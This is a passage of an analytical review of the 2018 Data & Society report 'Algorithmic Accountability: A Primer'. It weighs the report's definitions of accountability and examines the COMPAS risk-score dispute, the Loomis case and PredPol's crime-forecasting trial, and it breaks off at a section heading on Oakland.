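# Algorithmic Accountability: A Primer, a 2018 report prepared for members of the US Congress

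## What the primer says and how it defines algorithmic accountability

*Algorithmic Accountability: A Primer* is a short guide for lawmakers to the harm that software can do when it makes or guides decisions about people. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, published it on 18 April 2018. Robyn Caplan, Joan Donovan, Lauren Hanson and Jeanna Matthews (2018) originally wrote the text for a briefing of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the bloc of left-leaning Democrats in the US Congress. The briefing's title, "How Algorithms Perpetuate Racial Bias and Inequality", gives a fair idea of the emphasis.

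Most of the thinking in the primer predates the briefing. In the spring of 2017 Claire Fontaine and Caplan convened a reading group at the institute, and each member wrote a two-page case study of how questions of accountability arose in their own field, such as health, labour, education or child protective services. The primer's form reflects that origin. In about two dozen small pages, it gives a single worked example (the COMPAS risk scores that US courts use on defendants), six short discussions of complications, and then a definition and an appeal for regulation. Caplan and colleagues ran no experiments and gathered no data. They drew together the work of scholars and journalists for lawmakers, so the primer's value depends on how well it uses that work and how useful its central definition is. Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd's *Primer: Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), from the same institute,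 is a separate workshop paper on big data.

### The argument

The primer defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for how a computer should carry out a task. It compares an algorithm to a recipe, with known ingredients, explainable steps and a predictable dish. Organisations use algorithms to sort job applications, allocate social services, assess insurance, choose who sees a housing advert and estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The comparison fits much of this software poorly, because nobody writes the steps by hand. Developers feed the system records of past decisions, called training data, and it derives a rule from the patterns in them. If the past decisions were unfair, the rule will tend to be unfair too. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) recounts how Amazon built a recruiting system on its historical hiring data, in which men vastly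 outnumbered women, and the system discriminated against women.

Deleting the column marked "sex" or "race" does not fix this, because other data can stand in for the missing trait as a proxy, as a postcode does for race in a segregated city. Caplan and colleagues point out that software can in effect decide by race, income or gender without explicit reference to them, because there are many effective proxies. An audit, which tests what a system does and whom it affects, can help detect this. For instance, an auditor might submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results.

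Caplan and colleagues first use these basics to argue that algorithms are not neutral. They quote the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who calls an algorithm an "opinion embedded in mathematics". They also draw on Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who list three sources of bias: the social setting in which people design a system, its technical constraints, and the way people use it afterwards. The problem gets worse over time, because a system keeps the values of the period when it was made unless somebody keeps adjusting it. Their example is health care, where some doctors object to standardised treatment models because the underlying data leave out factors such as a poor patient's unstable living conditions.

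The primer accepts that automated decisions can be faster, more efficient and even fairer than human ones. It cites experiments at the University of Chicago in which people became much less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it was still more accurate than they were. It contrasts this with research by Virginia Eubanks and Safiya Noble on bias in automated systems, but does not discuss how the findings fit together. They are compatible, because a hiring program could make fewer mistakes than a recruiter overall and still make most of them about applicants from one group. The primer's COMPAS example makes a similar point, though the primer does not draw the connection.

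The primer uses Noble's term "technological redlining" for the outcome of greatest concern. In the original redlining, American lenders marked off Black neighbourhoods on maps and refused them mortgages and services. Noble, a professor of communication, defined the digital version specially for the primer as profiling that draws on people's identities and online activity, often without their knowledge, and that deepens racial, ethnic and gender discrimination in goods such as housing and education. The primer's example is Facebook's targeted adverts. The term suited an audience in Congress, which had already outlawed the older practice.

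Caplan and colleagues are less convincing when they write that technological redlining happens because people have no control over how others use data to profile them. Even an applicant with complete control of her own file would still be assessed by a model trained on other people's files. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) give a better account in *A relationship and not a thing*. They describe how, in machine learning, facts about one person affect what happens to others who resemble that person, so the harm starts in the collective data even though the law usually recognizes only an individual.

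Opacity makes it hard for outsiders to check a system for such effects. The primer draws on the scholar Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the system secret on purpose, for example as a trade secret. The people who inspect it may lack the training to understand it. Or the system may be so large and complex that even a knowledgeable engineer struggles to explain it. The distinction matters for policy because a law can override a trade secret and a budget can pay for trained inspectors, but neither will make an overly complex model understandable.

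Caplan and colleagues stop short of asking for full disclosure because the right amount of openness depends on the context. They note that even the little Twitter revealed about its trending topics helped bots and coordinated groups push topics onto the list. The ethicist Deborah Johnson has since complained that the debate on algorithmic accountability focuses on algorithms and their opacity, and so works with too narrow an idea of accountability. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the primer, which treats opacity as one of six complications. Another is the reuse of data for purposes it never suited. Employers, for instance, use credit reports in hiring decisions, although the primer calls the link between credit history and ability to do a job "dubious at best".

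Audits could catch some of this. Independent auditors have looked for discrimination in finance since the 1970s, but in 2018 there was no agreed standard for auditing algorithms. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, had proposed principles that would hold automated decisions to the same standard as human ones, and had left it to industry to apply them. A group of industry and university researchers wanted a social impact statement to accompany every algorithmic product. Meanwhile, outside reviewers lost access to Facebook's data when the company restricted it after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Caplan and colleagues therefore want a permanent structure for independent audits, open to researchers and civil organisations.

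Until one exists, journalists do much of the auditing. They compare a closed system's inputs with its outputs to infer how it works, or they collaborate with academics and whistleblowers. When a platform personalises what each user sees, they pool observations from many accounts. Some of the best-known evidence in the primer comes from journalists. But a newspaper cannot compel a company to hand over its records or to compensate anybody.

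Proving a fault does not settle who should answer for it. Caplan and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", an idea from Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, in which a person takes the blame for a system they do not fully control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver; here, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on the advice of a program is in a similar position. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, later developed the idea through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they mistakenly shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had known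 for weeks about the clogged pipe that began the trouble and had kept the plant running. Elish's close reading of a few accidents and their press coverage shows that people can shift blame to the nearest human, but not how often this happens.

Caplan and colleagues draw on Saurwein, Just and Latzer (2015), *Governance of algorithms*, for three ways to govern algorithms. The first is the market, where firms design safer products or customers leave risky ones. The second is self-regulation, where an industry adopts shared principles. The third is state intervention, for instance through taxes and subsidies. They say the right choice depends on the context, but they have little faith in self-regulation as it stood in 2018, which they call ad hoc. The market option also has a clear weakness in hiring, because the customer for recruiting software is the employer, so applicants can't stop using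 a risky product by taking their business elsewhere.

The primer closes with the claim that no agency develops standards, carries out audits or enforces the necessary policies, so technology has become "de facto law". It was fair to say that no agency had the specific duty to inspect algorithms across sectors. Taken literally, though, the claim goes too far, because laws against discrimination already bound employers, landlords and lenders, whatever tools they used, and agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforced them.

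### Two definitions and four demands

The primer defines algorithmic accountability twice. It begins by defining it as the process of "assigning responsibility for harm" when algorithmic decisions produce "discriminatory and inequitable outcomes". It ends by defining it as responsibility for how people create an algorithm and for "its impact on society", and adds that accountable systems include "a mechanism for redress" if harm occurs.

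Under the primer's opening definition, accountability begins only after a harm, and the harm must involve discrimination. The closing definition also covers the design of the system and any effect it has on society. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues' *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023) describes a case that shows the difference. A group of German journalists tested video-interview software and found that adding a bookcase to the background, or changing the tint of the picture, shifted candidates' scores significantly. A candidate who lost a job for this reason would have a grievance, but not obviously one about discrimination, so the opening definition would probably exclude her and the closing one would include her. A law based on the opening definition would look something like a civil-rights law, while one based on the closing definition would be closer to a product-safety law. On the institute's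 web page for the primer, Caplan and colleagues give only the narrower opening definition.

Their demands fit the wider one. They ask for:

- clear responsibility for the decisions that algorithms make, with the maker firmly in view, since the designers and their company take the final decision to put a system on the market;
- audits before and after release, which they call pre- and post-marketing trials, in the vocabulary of drug regulation;
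- standardised assessments of the harm that a system may do;
- redress for the people it harms.

Caplan and colleagues say all of this must rest on "enforceable policies", but they do not say who would carry out the audits, how large a disparity would count as a failure, or what a harmed person could claim.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job. Software the employer bought from a vendor gives her a low score, and a recruiter who sees only the score rejects her. Under the primer's definition, algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible for the harm and how she can have it remedied.

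The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability differently in 2007, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and academics in this field cite his definition more or less by default. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Wieringa used this scheme to organise a review of 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, with 93 at its core, and the review shows that many different parties can fill each role. The actor could be the manager who chose the software, the developer who built it or the recruiter who used it, and any of them might be held accountable personally or through the firm. The forum could be a legislature, a judge, an auditor, a body of professional peers or civil society.

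Under Bovens's definition, the employer, and perhaps the vendor, would have to explain the applicant's low score to a court or regulator with the power to reject the explanation. A private payment to her would hardly be enough if no such forum had been able to question the firm, a step the primer's definition does not require. But Bovens's definition does not require redress, so a regulator could question and fine the employer and the applicant would still have no job and no money.

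A month after the primer appeared, New and Castro (2018) proposed a competing approach in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Under their principle, an algorithmic system should have enough controls for its operator, the party that deploys it, to verify that it works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. If an employer uses a vendor's algorithm, the employer is therefore accountable. The proposal mostly leaves out the vendor because New and Castro argue that operators make the most important decisions about an algorithm's effect on society. Existing sector regulators would consider whether the employer had acted intentionally or negligently and set the penalty accordingly, with little or no penalty for an unintentional and harmless error.

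That is more specific than anything in the primer about what a regulator should ask. New and Castro's case for restraint is weaker. They argue that regulators will seldom need to step in because flawed algorithms usually hurt the organisations that use them, as when a bank loses money on a bad loan. They concede that this fails when the harm falls on the person the decision is about, as in parole. Hiring looks much like parole, because an employer with hundreds of qualified candidates loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting one of them and will probably never find out.

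Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, try to combine Bovens's relation between actor and forum with an older moral idea taken from Nissenbaum and the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances, and they give some guidance on answering these questions. Anyone who contributed to the harm through fault may be the actor, and anyone who suffered it, or a representative, should have a place in the forum. The rejected applicant can then demand an explanation herself, rather than being only the subject of a case between the employer and a regulator.

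Finding the fault is the hard part, a barrier Nissenbaum called "many hands" in 1996. The vendor may have adapted a model that another company trained on data that a third company collected, and the employer may have chosen the cut-off score. Each can blame the others. Cooper and colleagues believe that engineers can trace such harms to their source, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't demonstrate this.

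In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) think computer scientists should say exactly which definition of accountability they mean instead of trying to choose the best one, because small differences change what a system has to record. Their sharpest contrast is from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who counts punishment for failing to explain a decision as part of accountability, but not punishment for the decision itself. By that standard, an employer who fully and honestly explained a biased rejection would have done its duty, and any penalty for the bias would have to come from another rule.

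### Accountable to whom?

Neither definition in the primer specifies to whom the responsible party must answer, though the surrounding text offers hints. Caplan and colleagues complain that it is difficult to get technology corporations to answer for harm, want the public to know that proper oversight is in place, and regret the lack of an agency. They also write that the maker of COMPAS was "not accountable to any particular set of values". This wording is odd because a company can be judged against a set of values but can only answer to people or institutions.

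Because of this omission, the definition counts it as accountability when a company assigns responsibility in an internal memo, or when a court blames the nearest operator, which is the crumple zone that Caplan and colleagues warn against. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), also from Data & Society, adopts Bovens's definition and concludes that voluntary audits and transparency do not amount to accountability, because the firm is then both actor and forum. Metcalf and colleagues, including Emanuel Moss, who had belonged to the 2017 reading group, go further and argue that the public should watch the regulator too, chiefly through the courts, or the regulator's judgements will drift towards the priorities of the firms it oversees.

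The US cases that Metcalf and colleagues surveyed are discouraging for anyone taking that route. The rejected applicant might never learn that software had scored her. If she did, they explain, she would need documentation from the firms, standing to sue and expert evidence on how the system worked, and she would have to show that someone had intentionally denied her the job. New York City's Local Law 144 addresses part of this by requiring employers to tell jobseekers about such tools and to post independent bias audits.

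The primer's definition can still be defended as a guide for legislators. It is up to Congress to choose the forum, whether a court, an existing commission or a new agency, and a definition that named one would have prejudged that choice. Lawmakers first needed a person or company to hold responsible instead of the algorithm, and Caplan and colleagues are emphatic that "algorithms do not make mistakes, humans do". They avoid a slip that Metcalf and colleagues find throughout the debate, from making people accountable for algorithms to speaking of accountable algorithms, as if it were enough for a program to be explainable. Their insistence on redress also keeps attention on the applicant, whom a firm and its regulator could easily forget. This defence holds only if legislators then choose a forum. Otherwise, a bill could require a responsible officer, two rounds of audits and a standard assessment,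 meeting most of the primer's demands, yet let the company keep all the results to itself.

Scholars writing in 2025 and 2026 have mostly sided with Bovens on this point. *Accountability Capture* (2025) uses his model but reports that definitions still vary between institutions. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) calls for a forum that can request information from an agent, discuss it and impose sanctions. Kun also treats the AI itself as the agent, one that people cannot yet question, a view Caplan and colleagues would surely resist. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of large language models, is the strictest because it requires all five of its elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) for an accountability relation to hold. The primer's demands contribute to four of them. Redress has also become a more established part of the definition. *Designing for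 Accountable Agents* (2026) compares several older definitions and lists the power to provide redress among their common elements, along with sanctions and demands for change.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) focuses more on how people and organisations behave than on definitions. People who contest an AI system claim the role of a forum, a body to which the organisation must answer. The organisation may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse. The applicant seems most likely to meet deflection, with the employer referring her to the vendor and the vendor replying that the employer made the decision.

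## COMPAS risk scores in Broward County

The primer's worked example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Tim Brennan, a statistician, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. They built COMPAS to rate both a person's risk and the help that person might need, such as drug treatment. They sold the company in 2011, and it now trades as equivant.

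Staff collect 137 items on each defendant from the defendant's answers and criminal records. Race is not one of them. Some items ask whether a parent ever went to prison, or whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". The company, equivant, maintains in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most items have no effect on the risk score because the great majority measure needs. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reconstructed part of the method from the company's documentation. The general score combines the defendant's age and age at first arrest with subscales for criminal involvement, education and work, and substance abuse. The weights are a trade secret. The program then ranks the result against a local population on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as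 medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 7 therefore shows where the defendant ranks in that population, not a 70% chance of reoffending.

Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using COMPAS in 2008 to reduce crowding in its jail. Judges there see the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), Wisconsin used the scores at every step from sentencing to parole, and New York used them in its probation departments outside New York City. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) tested the program for Broward's sheriff and judged it about equally accurate for different races, but did not check whether it sorted the races differently into low and high risk.

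### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, made that check. Its reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. For the error rates, the reporters used 7,214 defendants who they believed had two years of follow-up. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but not a traffic ticket. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives the details.

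| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were labelled higher risk, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were labelled low risk, which was 461 out of 966 for white defendants. ProPublica took the racial differences in these rates as evidence of bias. It also compared defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record who had the same outcome afterwards, and estimated that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

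Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique that focused on the last row of the table, the positive predictive value. This is the share of people labelled higher risk who had a new arrest. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the label was about equally predictive for both groups, which statisticians call predictive parity.

Northpointe also objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* (2016) points out that the disparity grows if only high scores count, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

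Their answer on the groups' different arrest rates was weaker. They wrote that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own table shows the opposite. They seem to have confused the relative increase in the odds of a new arrest with the odds themselves. A higher-risk label multiplied the odds by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds and still ended up slightly below Black defendants.

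### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures in the dispute constrain each other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who have a new arrest, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula is just arithmetic, as the counts for Black defendants show. Of the 1,901 who had a new arrest, COMPAS correctly labelled 72% (1 − FNR), or 1,369 people, as higher risk. A predictive value of 63% means there were about 0.59 wrong higher-risk labels for every correct one, or 805 in total. Dividing these by the 1,795 people who had no new arrest gives a false positive rate of 45%.

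Of the 966 white defendants who had a new arrest, 52%, or 505, were correctly labeled higher risk. There were 0.69 wrong labels for each correct one, so 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, or 23%, were wrongly labeled higher risk.

If COMPAS had fully met Northpointe's own standard of fairness, with a predictive value of 60% for both groups, and had also missed 40% of reoffenders in both, the formula would give a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. This gap comes entirely from the difference in p, the rearrest rate. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates and the predictions are imperfect, a useful score with equal predictive value must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

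So ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the rows they chose. But the mathematics doesn't clear COMPAS, because the formula forces a smaller gap than the one in Broward. The Black false positive rate is 1.6 times the white rate in the even-handed version above, and it was 1.9 times in Broward. The formula also doesn't require courts to keep predictive value equal.

In a revision of the paper, Chouldechova (2017) considers equalising the false positive rates. To lower the Black rate to the white one while keeping predictive value equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, up from 28%. If predictive value could instead differ, and Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, the formula implies that a higher-risk label would be right for 70% of the Black defendants who received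 it and 59% of the white defendants. White defendants would then stay in jail on weaker forecasts than Black defendants.

Chouldechova thinks that it may sometimes be best to give up predictive parity, and that using a different cut-off score for each race could do this. In the United States, an explicit racial rule like this would invite a constitutional challenge.

### Later criticism of the data

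The Broward data became a standard test set for research on fairness, but for three years nobody seems to have noticed a mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the mistake by plotting the dates on which the county had scored people. ProPublica had rightly dropped defendants who had no new arrest and less than two full years of follow-up, but it kept those with equally short follow-up who had been arrested again. As a result, the data included 998 too many reoffenders.

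Without the defendants added by mistake, the share with a new arrest falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. Predictive values fall to 55% and 49%, respectively. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people who had no new arrest, and the mistake added no such people. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the share of those labelled higher risk who went on to a new arrest is 52%, not the 61% it reported. Chouldechova's argument also holds, because the two groups' rearrest rates still differ.

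Rudin and colleagues challenge ProPublica's other result, the 45% difference between otherwise similar defendants. Younger people reoffend more, and Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. They found that the score seems to fall with age along a curve, although the company's documentation describes a straight line. If analysts model age wrongly, some of its effect can appear to be an effect of race.

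They overstate the problem when they describe ProPublica's model as linear in age, since the published version uses three age bands. But one band covers everyone from 25 to 45, so the objection is still partly valid. When they modeled age more flexibly, they found that adding race hardly improved their predictions of a defendant's score.

They also tested a simple rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and no one else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. In their abstract, they call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the COMPAS gap is about 21 points, so age alone might account for half of it. Chouldechova also found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, prior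 offences and the seriousness of the charge. However, she modelled the effect of age as a straight line, so Rudin's objection applies in full to her model.

All these analyses use the same defendants from 2013 and 2014, so they can't show how COMPAS performs in 2026. The formula, the policing and the jail population may all have changed since then. A court that uses COMPAS today would need its own recent scores and outcomes to evaluate it.

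### Did COMPAS impose stricter sentences?

Data & Society's primer begins its account by claiming that "a newly-created algorithmic system has imposed stricter jail sentences on black defendants". The evidence supports very little of this. COMPAS was not new, since New York had begun a pilot in 2001. Broward County does not use risk scores in sentencing, as a sheriff's office official told ProPublica, and the reporters did not measure sentences. Their closest finding was a slight correlation in Broward between higher scores and longer detention before trial, which they said could have other causes. For instance, people with higher scores may be poorer and struggle to pay bail. The judge who handled most of the county's release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

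There is better evidence that scores can affect decisions. Barenstein mentions the economist Bo Cowgill, who used the Broward data and found a noticeable effect on pretrial decisions at the thresholds between risk categories.

ProPublica's evidence on sentencing is a case from Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw his scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in state prison. After Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said this was probably what he would have given without the scores. One case can show that a score lengthened a sentence, but not that scores lengthen Black defendants' sentences more than white defendants'.

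That could easily happen, though. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which everyone labelled high risk gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average racial difference in sentence length is then the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences are a year apart, the Broward rates imply that Black defendants in this group would get about two and a half extra months on average. The primer presented this effect as something ProPublica had already found. It would have been accurate to say that COMPAS could have this effect and to explain where to look for it.

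In the primer, Caplan and colleagues correctly report that COMPAS was about equally accurate for both races but made different kinds of mistakes for each. They illustrate its inputs with questions about separated parents and arrested friends, but none of the subscales that Rudin and colleagues list is about family or friends. Caplan and colleagues also write that COMPAS makes "sentencing recommendations to judges", but it produces scores. In its field guide, Northpointe describes these scores as support for staff to use alongside their own judgement when making decisions about placing offenders in the community.

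### Biased arrest data

The primer says the disparity arose because police have historically arrested Black people at a higher rate, so COMPAS "learned" from its training data to rate them as riskier. That worry is reasonable, and it also applies to crime-forecasting software for police, but the evidence doesn't show that this happened with COMPAS. Nobody outside the company has seen the data behind the weights. Rudin and colleagues point out that its makers developed COMPAS over years from sociological theory and research, not through modern machine learning. Age probably matters too, as the rule for under-25s shows, and a gap caused by age could arise even if the arrest records were unbiased.

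Rudin and colleagues' finding about race does not refute the primer. They asked whether race still affects the score after accounting for age and criminal history. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the bias is already in the criminal history, and holding that history constant hides it. They also had no data on the subscales for education and work or for substance abuse.

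Everyone in this dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, so biased arrests would distort that measure as well as the risk score. Chouldechova raises this problem, citing FBI figures that police clear about 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Many people counted as non-reoffenders may therefore not have been caught. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, then p in her formula partly reflects policing. In the extreme case, Black and white defendants in Broward might reoffend equally often, and the unequal errors would then result from unequal arrests rather than the defendants' conduct. The arrest figures could also be a fair guide to conduct. The Broward records can't show which is true, because they omit crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

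Studies of other risk scores don't settle the question either. ProPublica cites a study of about 34,000 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that Black offenders had higher average scores on a different tool but concluded that bias did not explain the difference. But ProPublica also cites Canadian researchers who suspected, in a 2013 study, that bias within the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" reoffending in the United States.

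### Would a standard have settled the dispute?

Caplan and colleagues conclude that the conflict arose because there was no standard definition of algorithmic bias and no mechanism for holding anyone accountable. They complain that Northpointe was free to create its own definition of fairness. That is a little harsh, since predictive parity and closely related criteria were already established in educational and psychological testing, and the primer itself calls Northpointe's criterion "very commonly accepted". But the company did get to choose which established criterion to meet.

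A public standard would have ended the argument by specifying which measure of fairness to use. COMPAS would have come close to meeting a legal requirement of equal predictive value, but would have fallen far short of one for equal error rates. Under either requirement, the other disparity would have remained and would still have sent people to jail.

The primer cites Chouldechova's paper for the definition that COMPAS met but omits her main result, that this definition conflicts with the one ProPublica used. A member of Congress could have come away from the briefing believing that experts only needed to agree on what bias means, when the harder task is to decide who should bear the mistakes. That decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't.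 Legislatures seem better suited than software companies to debate such estimates.

There is still a good case for a standard that could require vendors to publish error rates and predictive value for each group before a county buys the product. Broward used COMPAS for eight years before anybody reported its false positives by race, which ProPublica did using only public records and fairly simple arithmetic.

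### Loomis and the attempt at redress

The courts provided a mechanism for accountability, contrary to the claim that there was none. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge told Eric Loomis, who had been charged with driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing from police, that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge sentenced him to eight years and six months. Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of a secret score violated his right to due process.

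In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis*. It held that he could check the answers and records that went into his score, even though he could not see how the program weighed them, and that the sentencing judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. The court also held that a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not be the determining factor. Any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must also warn in writing, among other things, that the method is a trade secret and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

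The court was therefore a forum in the sense of Bovens's definition of accountability. It heard a complaint, asked for reasons and changed official practice, almost two years before the primer appeared. But Loomis himself got no relief. The state of Wisconsin had to answer his complaint, and Northpointe did not have to disclose or change its formula. The cautions are also hard to act on, because a judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk of minority offenders still doesn't know by how much, or whether it does so for the defendant.

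Another case casts doubt on the court's confidence that a defendant can protect himself by checking the inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, lost a bid for parole after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he found the error only afterwards, and he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score without knowing the formula.

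Rudin and colleagues suspect that such errors are common. They list people in Broward with long records and very low scores, including a man with 40 prior charges who received the lowest possible score for violence, though they can't prove that any of these scores is wrong. They recommend that the criminal justice system stop using secret formulas. Simple published rules, based on little more than age and the number of past offences, have predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS in several datasets, including Broward's. Such a rule might still have unequal error rates, but Rodríguez could have used it to calculate his score with the correct answer and shown the parole board the difference.

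## PredPol's crime forecasts and Facebook's targeted adverts

The other two systems that Data & Society's primer singles out affect people who seldom know about them, whereas a defendant in Broward County could at least learn that he had a COMPAS score. PredPol picked city blocks for police to patrol, and Facebook's advertising system chose who saw an advert for a flat or a job.

### PredPol and the aftershock formula

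The primer gives PredPol as its example of an algorithm built for one purpose and then used for another. Caplan and colleagues write that the company took an algorithm "designed to predict earthquakes" and used it to send police to crime hotspots. They object that crime data differ from earthquake data and, as with COMPAS, worry about racially biased arrest records.

What the founders borrowed was a model of aftershocks. The idea is that one burglary makes another in the same place more likely for a while, much as one tremor is followed by others. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into boxes 150 metres across and give each box an expected number of crimes per day:

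λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past 365 days of records. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the same box, which occurred at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which this effect fades. Every morning the software re-estimates these values, ranks the boxes and puts the top twenty on a map for officers.

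If a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a car theft adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, doubling it to 0.04. A week later, half of the addition has faded and the rate is 0.03. A second car theft that day would raise the rate to 0.05.

The formula only counts recorded crimes. Suppose another box has the same background rate and the same two thefts, but nobody reports them and no officer is nearby. Its rate stays at 0.02, so the first box looks two and a half times as risky. If police then patrol the first box and record offences they would otherwise have missed, its rate rises again. These extra records also raise its background rate for the next year.

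Patrols can also lower a box's ranking, because fewer crimes are recorded there if officers scare off thieves. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out patrols, and suggest adding patrol times and places. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the crime. Householders can report a burglary wherever the police are, but officers mostly find drug possession by looking for it.

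### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the software in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a police analyst separately chose their boxes, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and ran for a total of 510 days across the three divisions.

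The software chose better boxes than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not have the map being scored, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. In two districts of Kent, in England, where officers never saw the maps, the figures were 9.8% for the software and 6.8% for the analysts in one district, and 6.8% and 4.0% in the other. Most crime happened outside the boxes, but they covered only about 1% of the land in Southwest and about 0.1% in Kent.

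The evidence that the software reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% reduction, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. They based this on the software days alone, not on a comparison with analyst days, and found that crime was lower on days when officers spent more minutes in the boxes. But nobody assigned those minutes at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they presumably had less of it on days with a lot of crime. That could produce the same pattern even if the patrols deterred nobody.

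On analyst days the relationship was about half as strong and not statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and the difference between them is only about 0.8 times its standard error. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so it does not show that the software's map worked better. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. These counts are too small to rule out an effect of a few per cent, so the trial leaves open whether the software prevented any crime. The paper discloses that two of its seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three more sat on the company's board of advisers.

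### Skewed records in Oakland and elsewhere

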